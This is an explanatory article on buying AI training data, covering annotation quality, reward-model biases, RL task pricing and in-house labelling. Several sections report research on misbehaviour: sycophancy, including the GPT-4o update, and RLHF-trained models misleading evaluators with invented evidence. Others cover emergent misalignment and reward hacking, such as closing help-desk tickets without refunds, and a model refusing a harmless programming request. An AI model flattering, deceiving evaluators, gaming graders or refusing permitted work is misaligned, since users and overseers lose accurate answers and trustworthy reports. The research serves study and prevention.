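Training can make a model more flattering even when annotators reject blatant flattery. Suppose a model writes ten kinds of agreeing reply. Nine are mildly flattering and each beats an honest correction in 60% of comparisons, while the tenth is so fawning that it loses 99% of the time. The ten have a slightly lower average score than the correction, but training can drop the fawning reply and keep the other nine. If agreeing replies start at half of the total, split evenly among the ten kinds, their share rises to 82% at β = 4 under the formula for idealised training.

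Fein and colleagues found similar behaviour in their five reward models. They tested each model only on questions it had judged correctly without a hint. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. This tendency was harder to remove than the bias against hedging. Every simple correction that reduced agreement with mistaken users also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had some other drawback.

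Language models used as judges may favour flattery more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote replies to make them more flattering and asked people, reward models and general-purpose chat models to compare the versions. People chose the flattering version about half the time and reward models chose it at a similar rate, but chat models chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. A customer that replaces human annotators with a chat model could therefore get labels that favour flattery more often.

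The best-known case of flattery in a released product came from users' ratings. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

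OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI does not attribute the problem to vendors' labels. Better labels might not have helped, because the new signals would still have diluted them.

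In OpenAI's checks before release, some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the model scored well on standard tests, the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The company released the model on the basis of the good results and later called this the wrong decision.

Vendors' annotators may be less prone to this bias than users. A user who rates a reply to their own question may share a misconception in the question, and so prefer a reply that confirms it. An independent annotator is often free of that misconception. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on users' ratings produces more sycophancy than training on independent labels, but they did not test this.

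### Length, lists and jargon

An answer's style can also affect a reward model's choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with one strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices, so the model tended to reward features that people slightly disliked.

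The training data partly explains this. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the data behind these reward models, an answer with a list beat one without a list 65.5% of the time, and an answer with jargon beat one without it 54.4% of the time. People in the experiment liked lists about as much as the reward models did, so that preference may be genuine. But on jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of people more than half the time. The models had apparently learned a strong preference from a slight one in the labels, which may itself have come from other differences between the answers.

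Bharadwaj and colleagues then added training pairs that ranked a good answer above a version rewritten with more jargon, padding or vagueness. The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose by about four or five points for lists and flattery, which the models had not favoured more than people did. A developer should therefore measure a bias before trying to correct it.

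Attempts to correct a preference for long answers have also overcorrected. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to school maths problems with correct ones, some of normal length and some padded to almost three times as long. An older reward model could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones at normal length but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, did worse when the correct answer was padded and sometimes chose a short wrong one. An instruction to prefer short answers could teach a model a similar bias if annotators applied it without checking the facts.

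### Models that persuade their evaluators

Training on human approval can also make wrong answers harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five people with experience of reading and answering questions, and 10 students who could program in Python, judged answers from before and after training. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers.

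| Task | Source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a passage | Judgments made without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions on a passage | Chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | The two simplest tests for each program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The question-answering models learned to support wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' quick tests. A customer who relied on these approval rates would have concluded that the models were improving.

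The evaluators had only three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, so someone reading 250 words a minute would have covered a fifth of one in that time. More time would probably have exposed some of the errors. But the models learned to mislead even when the reward came from people who had no time limit, as in the first row. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models' accuracy improved, and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

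The experiment is old and used small models, but it supports OpenAI's 2019 warning about letting annotators evaluate a model trained on their own labels.

### Wrong demonstrations

A model can learn a mistake from a demonstration that contains it. Under some conditions, training on wrong demonstrations about one subject can also change how the model behaves on other subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

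In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied the effect of consistent errors by having GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct and incorrect answers to each. They then trained copies of GPT-4o on the answers. A copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user wanted money quickly. Answers with subtle mistakes caused slightly more of this behaviour than absurd ones. Subtle mistakes are also the ones a non-specialist reviewer is most likely to miss.

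Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers to find out what share of bad ones causes broad misbehaviour. It appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for insecure code the share had to reach 75%. With only 5% bad answers, a pattern in the model's internal activity that they associate with a "toxic persona" had already strengthened, while their behavioural tests still found no misbehaviour. The 25% figure is therefore not a safety limit for other data, and they note that deliberate poisoning in earlier studies changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

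The damage was also easy to reverse. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misbehaviour of a model trained on insecure code to almost zero, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers check the data they use near the end of training especially carefully.

A vendor's ordinary mistakes are unlikely to have such dramatic effects. The bad answers in this experiment came from a model told to be wrong, whereas a vendor's errors are mostly isolated slips by people trying to help. When Wang and colleagues trained models on ordinary human-written data, broad misbehaviour appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or had already shown some misbehaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained models on human-written web pages about villains and domination.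 These pages did not reliably cause broad misbehaviour, but artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. The question-and-answer format could explain part of that difference, and demonstrations share that format. Neither study tested a large set of sincere but mistaken demonstrations from paid annotators.

Correct demonstrations can also teach bad habits if they share an accidental pattern. Developers assemble training data from many separate sets, and a model may learn to recognise a set by its style. For example, if all the coding questions use formal language, the model may start to answer any formal question with code. Murray, Qi and colleagues (*Chunky Post-Training*, 2026) built a tool that searches for such behaviour and found it in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The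 correct answer is 5+8=13." Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request, citing the request's financial vocabulary.

Commercial developers keep their training data private, so Murray and colleagues looked for the causes of model faults in Tülu 3, an open model with public data. They traced several of its faults to patterns in particular sets of demonstrations, and removing or rebalancing that data reduced the faults. Checking labels one at a time would not have found these patterns, because each label could be correct on its own. A customer that buys all its refusals from one vendor and all its coding answers from another should compare the sets before training on them together.

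### Graders that a model can cheat

In an RL environment, a consistent grading error is a loophole that the model can learn to exploit. Suppose the grader for the shop's mock help desk checks only that the ticket says "resolved". Early in training, perhaps one attempt in 100 closes the ticket without refunding the customer, so an audit at that stage would find a false-pass rate of about 1%. Every such attempt earns full marks, usually with less work than a real refund, so training makes it more common, and by the end the model might do it every time. Researchers call this reward hacking. A grader's error rate on early attempts is therefore a poor guide to the harm it will do if all the errors come from one loophole.

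Cheating can also affect behaviour outside the task. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained an open 70-billion-parameter model on coding problems with a grader it could fool. Models that learned to cheat also behaved worse in unrelated tests of honesty and resistance to oversight. Models that never learned to cheat did not, and neither did models trained with a repaired grader. The instructions contained hints about the loopholes, so the experiment does not show how often a model would find one unaided.

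Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the wider misbehaviour, although the model still cheated. Jose and Stastny suggest that, without this instruction, the model associates cheating with bad behaviour in general. Another group tried the instruction on other models and found no measurable benefit. Jose and Stastny also used thousands of artificial documents to try to teach the model beforehand that cheating was harmless. The model then spoke more favourably of cheating, but behaved even worse after learning to cheat.

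OpenAI found a milder effect. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. The effect therefore seems to vary with the model and the training. Fixing the grader prevents the problem by removing its cause.

### Which of these errors would experts prevent?

Experts can catch persuasive errors that other annotators lack the knowledge to notice, such as a confident but wrong diagnosis. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends expert labels and fact-checking where annotators prefer fluent wrong answers. Experts also need time to check the answers. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues knew Python, but training the model still made them approve more wrong programs.

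Expertise offers less protection against consistent errors when both answers are correct. A doctor who sees two sound explanations may still prefer the longer or more assured one, and the reward model will learn that preference. To counter the preference for length, the textbook recommends length-controlled evaluations and separate labels for style. Experts given the same unclear instructions can also make the same mistake. If a customer asks for "authoritative" answers without saying when to admit doubt, a hundred lawyers may all penalise an honest caveat.

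Shared working conditions could have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress may shift many annotators' preferences the same way, perhaps towards emotionally intense, validating replies. Agreement checks would miss such a shift. The idea is still a hypothesis, and most public evidence of such stress comes from content moderation rather than from comparing answers.

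A customer can check whether annotators share a preference by hiding test pairs in their work, each differing in only one respect. Suppose two replies give the same correct answer and express the same justified doubt, but one is padded. If annotators had no preference about length, they would choose the padded reply in 65 or more of 100 such pairs only about 0.2% of the time. The customer can also write gold questions whose right answer is the shorter, less certain or less agreeable reply. An annotator who always picks the more confident reply will fail the questions where the less certain one is right, whatever their qualifications.

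A loophole in a grader remains even when experts provide better answers. To find the one in the help-desk example, someone has to try to close the ticket without paying the refund. A support worker who knows the usual shortcuts might be good at this, but so might a programmer who has never worked in a shop.

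## When is the higher price worth paying?

A $5 label can work out cheaper than a $1 label if the customer throws fewer away and spends less on checking. The price to compare is the cost per usable item:

cost per usable item = (price + checking cost) / share that passes

### When checking costs more than the label

Suppose the shop wants customers' messages sorted into 40 kinds of complaint. A commodity annotation firm charges $1 a label. The shop spends $2 checking each one and finds that half are right, so a usable label costs ($1 + $2) / 0.5 = $6. An expert vendor charges $5 a label, the shop spends an average of 50 cents a label on checking, and 95% are right, so a usable label costs ($5 + $0.50) / 0.95 = $5.79. The expert vendor is slightly cheaper here, but a change in almost any of these numbers can reverse the result.

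| Change to the example | Cost per usable $1 label | Cost per usable $5 label |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.00 | $5.79 |
| 75% of the cheap labels pass | $4.00 | $5.79 |
| 25% of the cheap labels pass | $12.00 | $5.79 |
| Checking a cheap label costs 50 cents | $3.00 | $5.79 |
| The expert vendor charges $10 instead of $5 | $6.00 | $11.05 |
| The shop spends $2 checking every expert label | $6.00 | $7.37 |

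In the last row, the shop cuts its checking cost to 50 cents a label by giving the $2 check to only one expert label in four. It therefore misses most of the wrong labels, and about 3.8% of its final data is wrong. A shop that can accept that error rate saves money by sampling. One that needs every label to be right has to check them all, and the cheap labels are then the better buy. Sampling would not work for the cheap labels, because 43% of the labels kept would be wrong.

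Payment terms can also determine whether the higher price is worth paying. If the low-cost firm charges only for labels that pass, a usable label costs $5 ($1 for the label and $4 for checking), which is less than the expert label would cost on the same terms.

A buyer of preference labels could skip quality checks and buy more labels instead, as long as the errors are random. When annotators reverse 20% of their choices on close calls, a reward model needs about 2.8 times as many labels as it would without errors. At $1 per label, the information in one error-free label therefore costs about $2.80. At $5 per label with 5% errors, it costs $6.17. The $1 labels remain the better value until their error rate reaches almost 30%. They lose this advantage if the annotators share a mistake, because more labels then reinforce it.

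The higher price can be worth paying for expert work because cheaper attempts are so rarely usable. The legal question with its rubric costs $1,125, plus $150 for an independent lawyer's check. If 90% of such items pass, each usable one costs about $1,417. A generalist might write one for $200, but the check would still cost $150, so a quarter of the generalist's items would have to pass to match the expert's cost per usable item. Few people without legal training could reach that pass rate.

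### Do cheap tasks waste computing?

The formula leaves out the cost of using an item after the customer accepts it. For RL environments that cost can be large, because the model attempts each task many times on expensive chips. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) concluded that developers should pay much more per task. All three worked at Mechanize, which sells such tasks.

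They reported that the tasks then in use took about 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) per attempt, and expected this to reach half a million within a year because lengths had been growing fivefold annually. Their estimate prices tokens at $15 per million, the rate xAI charged customers for Grok 4's output. The group of 64 attempts comes from the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and the five reuses are their own assumption.

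500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 per attempt

$7.50 × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 per task

At the older length of 100,000 tokens, the total is $480, which is why they already thought it inefficient to pay much less than $500 for a task. They argued that data and computing are complements, so a developer that spends heavily on one and skimps on the other wastes most of its money.

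With $2,400 of computing included, a $100 task costs $2,500 and a $2,000 task costs $4,400. The $2,000 task is therefore worth buying if the model learns at least 1.8 times as much from it, rather than the 20 times that the task prices alone would require. That seems quite possible when the $100 task has a faulty grader.

The main objection is that attempts cost far less than $7.50. A blog post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put a long attempt at a hard software task at $0.10 to $1. At that rate, Mechanize's 320 attempts per task would cost $32 to $320 in computing. To justify its price, the model would then have to learn between 5.5 and 15 times as much from the $2,000 task as from the $100 one, which is much harder to believe.

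Part of the gap comes from how one prices a chip's time. Erdil and colleagues used the price customers pay because a developer could sell the computing instead of training with it. That is fair when customers would buy all of it, but a developer with spare capacity should count only its own costs. If those were a third of the price, an attempt would cost $2.50 and the total would be $800.

A reader of the Redwood post objected that the computing would be 10 to 100 times as expensive, guessing that developers make about 10,000 attempts rather than 100 to 1,000. The reader multiplied 100 training steps by 100 attempts per step, but that looks like the count for a whole training run, which usually spreads its attempts over many tasks.

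Newer prices suggest that both sides were describing real models. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) lists the cost per task for five models on the company's own set of office work. The last column is that cost multiplied by 320 attempts.

| Model | Cost per task, October 2026 | Cost of 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $8.19 | $2,621 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.96 | $2,227 |
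| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.09 | $669 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $1.26 | $403 |
| Ultramarine 1 Flash | $0.13 | $42 |

The first four models ran at their highest reasoning setting, and training attempts may well be shorter. Still, $7.50 is reasonable for an expensive model reasoning at length, as is $0.10 to $1 for a small one. Mechanize's argument therefore makes sense for a developer training a flagship model on long tasks, but it gives the maker of a small model little reason to spend thousands of dollars on each task.

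### What buyers paid

Erdil and colleagues forecast in August 2025 that developers would probably be paying a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models within about a year. In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The interviewees worked at environment startups and at both leading and newer AI developers. Several agreed on a range of $200 to $2,000 per task. One startup founder said $20,000 "would be rare but possible", and such prices came up for especially complex software tasks.

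About halfway through the forecast period, the typical price was still below a few thousand dollars, and some buyers were paying less than half of the $500 that Mechanize had called the efficient minimum. Prices may have risen since, but no comparable public range seems to exist for later in the year. The forecast looks too high for an ordinary task and about right for the hardest ones.

In August 2026 Google was discussing a payment of about $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). Google had completed the deal by 12 September, and Besiroglu had joined Google DeepMind, according to IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). The deal shows that Google badly wanted people who can build good tasks, but it is weak evidence of the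 right price for one task, since Google was also paying for the staff's future work.

The simulated software around a task is a separate cost. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that a copy of a website costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as the office chat program Slack. A single copy can support hundreds of tasks. Spread over 300 tasks, the website adds about $67 to each and the Slack copy adds $1,000, so judging an environment's price requires knowing how many different tasks it can hold.

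Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the vendor sell the same task to other developers. The extra money keeps the task from rivals but doesn't improve it. Exclusivity is worth something if the task involves an unusual skill, but very little if the task is a copy of a food-delivery site that another vendor can build next month.

Anthropic's leaders discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year, but *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the investment firm Wing VC, puts the company's annual spending on coding and computer-use environments at tens of millions of dollars, likely to grow three to five times into 2026. Even fivefold growth from $99 million would bring it to less than $500 million. The plan may have included other kinds of purchases, or Anthropic may have discussed buying more than it did. Kourabi and Patel think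 that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, probably to make their products interchangeable and push prices down. If so, it does not expect to pay a premium for long.

### What buyers mean by quality

Barber and Denain's interviewees most often wanted graders that a model cannot cheat. A high score has to mean that the model did the task, and one founder said that getting this right takes "many many iterations". A researcher at one AI developer complained about website copies so full of bugs that they were useless for training.

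The next consideration was task difficulty. A model trained with GRPO learns by comparing its attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing when they all pass or all fail. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2% to 3% of attempts. With a 2% success rate, all 64 attempts in a group would fail 27% of the time. With a success rate of one in 1,000, they would all fail 94% of the time, so most groups, at $480 each ($7.50 an attempt), would teach the model nothing. Once a model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might drop the task for harder ones.

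A task that the model never solves may be either hard or impossible. To find out which, one founder suggested giving it to another annotator who has not seen the solution. Buyers also wanted tasks of varying difficulty, so that a model improving on the easier ones starts to solve those it could not solve before.

A customer can measure a task's difficulty before accepting it by having its model try the task 64 times. This trial counts as a checking cost in the formula. Suppose 30% of a cheap vendor's $200 tasks are usable, and 90% of an expensive vendor's $1,500 tasks. At $7.50 an attempt, the trial costs $480 per task, so a usable task costs $2,267 from the cheap vendor and $2,200 from the expensive one. At 50 cents an attempt, the trial costs $32, and a usable task costs $773 from the cheap vendor and $1,702 from the expensive one. How much the vendors differ in value therefore depends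 on what the customer pays per attempt. Someone still has to read the successful attempts to check whether the model cheated.

Paying more does not guarantee any of this, because the extra money may go only towards hiring people with credentials. One founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard" and that the bottleneck is managing them and controlling quality.

### Tasks that cost almost nothing to check

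When a computer can check candidate tasks, a customer can afford to discard nearly all of them. Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a collection of Python tasks, came from about 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. A language model worked out how to install each program. The pipeline kept a task only if at least one test failed before the original programmer's fix, all the failing tests passed after it, and nothing else broke. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the candidates. If each candidate cost 10 cents to process, a usable task would cost about $2.10.

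DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub to train its V3.2 model. At $200 to $2,000 each, buying that many from a vendor would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would turn away from mass-produced tasks, but this has not happened for coding.

AI can now also write the tasks. *CodeMidas* (Luo, 2026) describes agents that read existing programs, specify what a part of the program should do, and create tests by running the original code. The agents filter the tasks by attempting them repeatedly. This produced 5,545 tasks in 23 programming languages. Training on them improved the MiMo-V2.5 model on all five benchmarks, including a 17% gain on building whole programs, and using more of the good tasks improved it further.

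A broken task can pass an automatic check, and the many broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro also came from an automated process. A developer that mass-produces tasks may still want engineers to inspect the ones its model keeps failing.

Law, consulting and finance lack such tests, because a program cannot tell whether a memo shows good judgment. Paper Instruments still generated tasks in these fields by machine, shaping the reward separately for each task. Training on them raised an open model's scores by an average of 4.1 points across six benchmarks of professional work. The company sells the resulting model, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The gain is also measured against the untrained model, so it does not show whether tasks written by lawyers and bankers would have raised scores more.

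Even expert vendors use AI for much of the production. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor explains that lawyers from leading firms base a scenario on a real project and outline the messages, emails and files that would go with it. AI then helps fill in the documents. This is a sensible use of a lawyer's time, but it gives the customer a reason to ask how many expert hours the price includes.

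### Stretching a small set of human labels

A developer can combine human and AI labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started with a small set of preference labels that people had checked carefully. Annotators could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. A group of language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-labelled examples to guide them on each one.

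The researchers trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it on the human labels. For each pair it got wrong, they looked for up to eight similar pairs in their unlabelled pool and had the language models label them. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In a second stage, which involved no people, they applied the resulting reward models and the language models to tens of millions of public preference pairs. They kept 26 million pairs in total.

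A reward model with 8 billion parameters trained on this data averaged 79.3 across seven tests. The best earlier open model in Liu and colleagues' comparison had 70 billion parameters and scored 73.8. They also report that the results got worse when they removed parts of the process, including the human labels and the rules for producing them.

At $10 each, a million expert labels would cost $10 million. If experts labelled only 10,000 pairs, for $100,000, a language model could label the other 990,000 for about $2,000, at the 2024 price of a fifth of a cent per label. Ten thousand good labels may be worth a high price when they guide the other 990,000. An error in one of them also matters more, since the language models may copy it, and a second stage that keeps pairs on which the models agree would not remove a mistake they share.

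Models have already replaced people for some of the simpler work. After Llama 3.1 was released in 2024, Interconnects observed that models wrote better answers than people did to all but the most specialised instructions. Thomas Scialom, who worked on post-training at Meta, said he would spend "100%" of his data budget on preferences rather than demonstrations. The post also warned that vendors could no longer guarantee that their data was free of AI writing, so customers who pay for human answers may get a chatbot's, which do not justify the higher price.

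*Don't build an RL environment startup*, a blog post aimed at would-be founders, extends this to experts. It argues that data that teaches a skill loses almost all its value once models have learned the skill, because they can then produce more of it cheaply. It predicts that software engineers and people with doctorates who earn $50 to $200 an hour will no longer be needed, like the low-paid annotators before them. That may be right about any particular skill, but vendors can keep moving to harder ones for as long as experts can do things that models cannot. It therefore makes sense for customers to buy expert data shortly before using it, and to be wary of paying five times as much for exclusive rights to data that may be obsolete in a year.

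### Annotators on the payroll

A developer that wants experts can also hire them itself. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" as developers built their own data teams. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI is building such a team to rely less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake. xAI has advertised for its own "AI tutors" since its launch, and Google's deal with Mechanize brought in people who had been selling their work as outside suppliers.

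The obvious saving from hiring experts directly is the vendor's share. At Mercor's recent split, a customer that spends $15 million a year pays $10 million to experts and $5 million to Mercor. That $5 million could instead pay for many recruiters, reviewers and programmers. A customer that spends $1.5 million would have only $500,000 for the same jobs, which might pay for two or three people in San Francisco, so it is probably better off with a vendor.

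A developer must keep paying in-house labellers between projects, whereas a vendor's idle contractors cost the vendor almost nothing. In-house work therefore suits a steady need, such as judging how a chatbot should handle politics or medical worries, better than a short project, such as three weeks of petroleum engineering. It also keeps the developer's plans private and works especially well in AI research, where the developer already employs the experts.

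### Can a model replace the expert grader?

Much of the premium pays for judgment, so its future depends partly on whether models can grade as well as specialists. Models are good at the work itself. OpenAI's GDPval test uses tasks from 44 occupations, written with professionals who averaged 14 years' experience. Kourabi and Patel reported in January 2026 that experts rated GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, as good as or better than a professional on about 71% of these tasks. But OpenAI still used human experts for the rating, and writing a good answer is a different skill from finding the faults in someone else's.

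Evidence on grading is less direct. Models saved IslamicTurathBench's experts a lot of reading, but only about a quarter of the questions the models flagged needed fixing. A developer that trusted every flag would have changed hundreds of sound questions. This doesn't show whether today's best models match paid experts. To test that, both would have to grade the same answers, with independent specialists settling the disagreements.

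Until a developer has run such a test in its own field, it can split the grading between models and an expert. Suppose an expert charges $150 an hour and takes 15 minutes to grade an answer, so that grading 1,000 answers costs $37,500. If two different models each grade all 1,000 at $1 per answer and disagree on 200, having the expert grade only those 200 brings the total to $9,500. Having the expert also grade 50 answers on which the models agreed adds $1,875 and gives the developer a chance of catching mistakes that both models make.

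### Matching the supplier to the task

A developer may sensibly use every kind of supplier. The choice should depend on how hard it is to tell a good item from a bad one and how much the developer will spend on using the item.

| Task | Likely best source | What to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two replies about the kettle refund | A commodity annotation firm or a language model | Clear instructions and gold questions |
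| Judging what a community finds offensive | A commodity annotation firm that can recruit from that community | A representative group of people |
| Fixing faults in ordinary software | Automatic production from existing code | Engineers' time on tasks the model keeps failing |
| Writing a legal question and its rubric | An expert vendor | A second lawyer from outside the vendor |
| Simulating a specialist's workplace for a flagship model | An expert vendor, or in-house staff if the need is steady | Attempts to cheat the grader, and a trial of the difficulty |
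| Judging how a model should follow the developer's own rules | In-house staff | Training and time to discuss hard cases |

Many orders combine several kinds of work. A mock law office, for example, needs a lawyer to decide what a competent memo must contain, a programmer to make the document system work, and a language model to write 300 routine emails for the files. If a vendor charges the lawyer's rate for all three, the customer can ask for separate prices.
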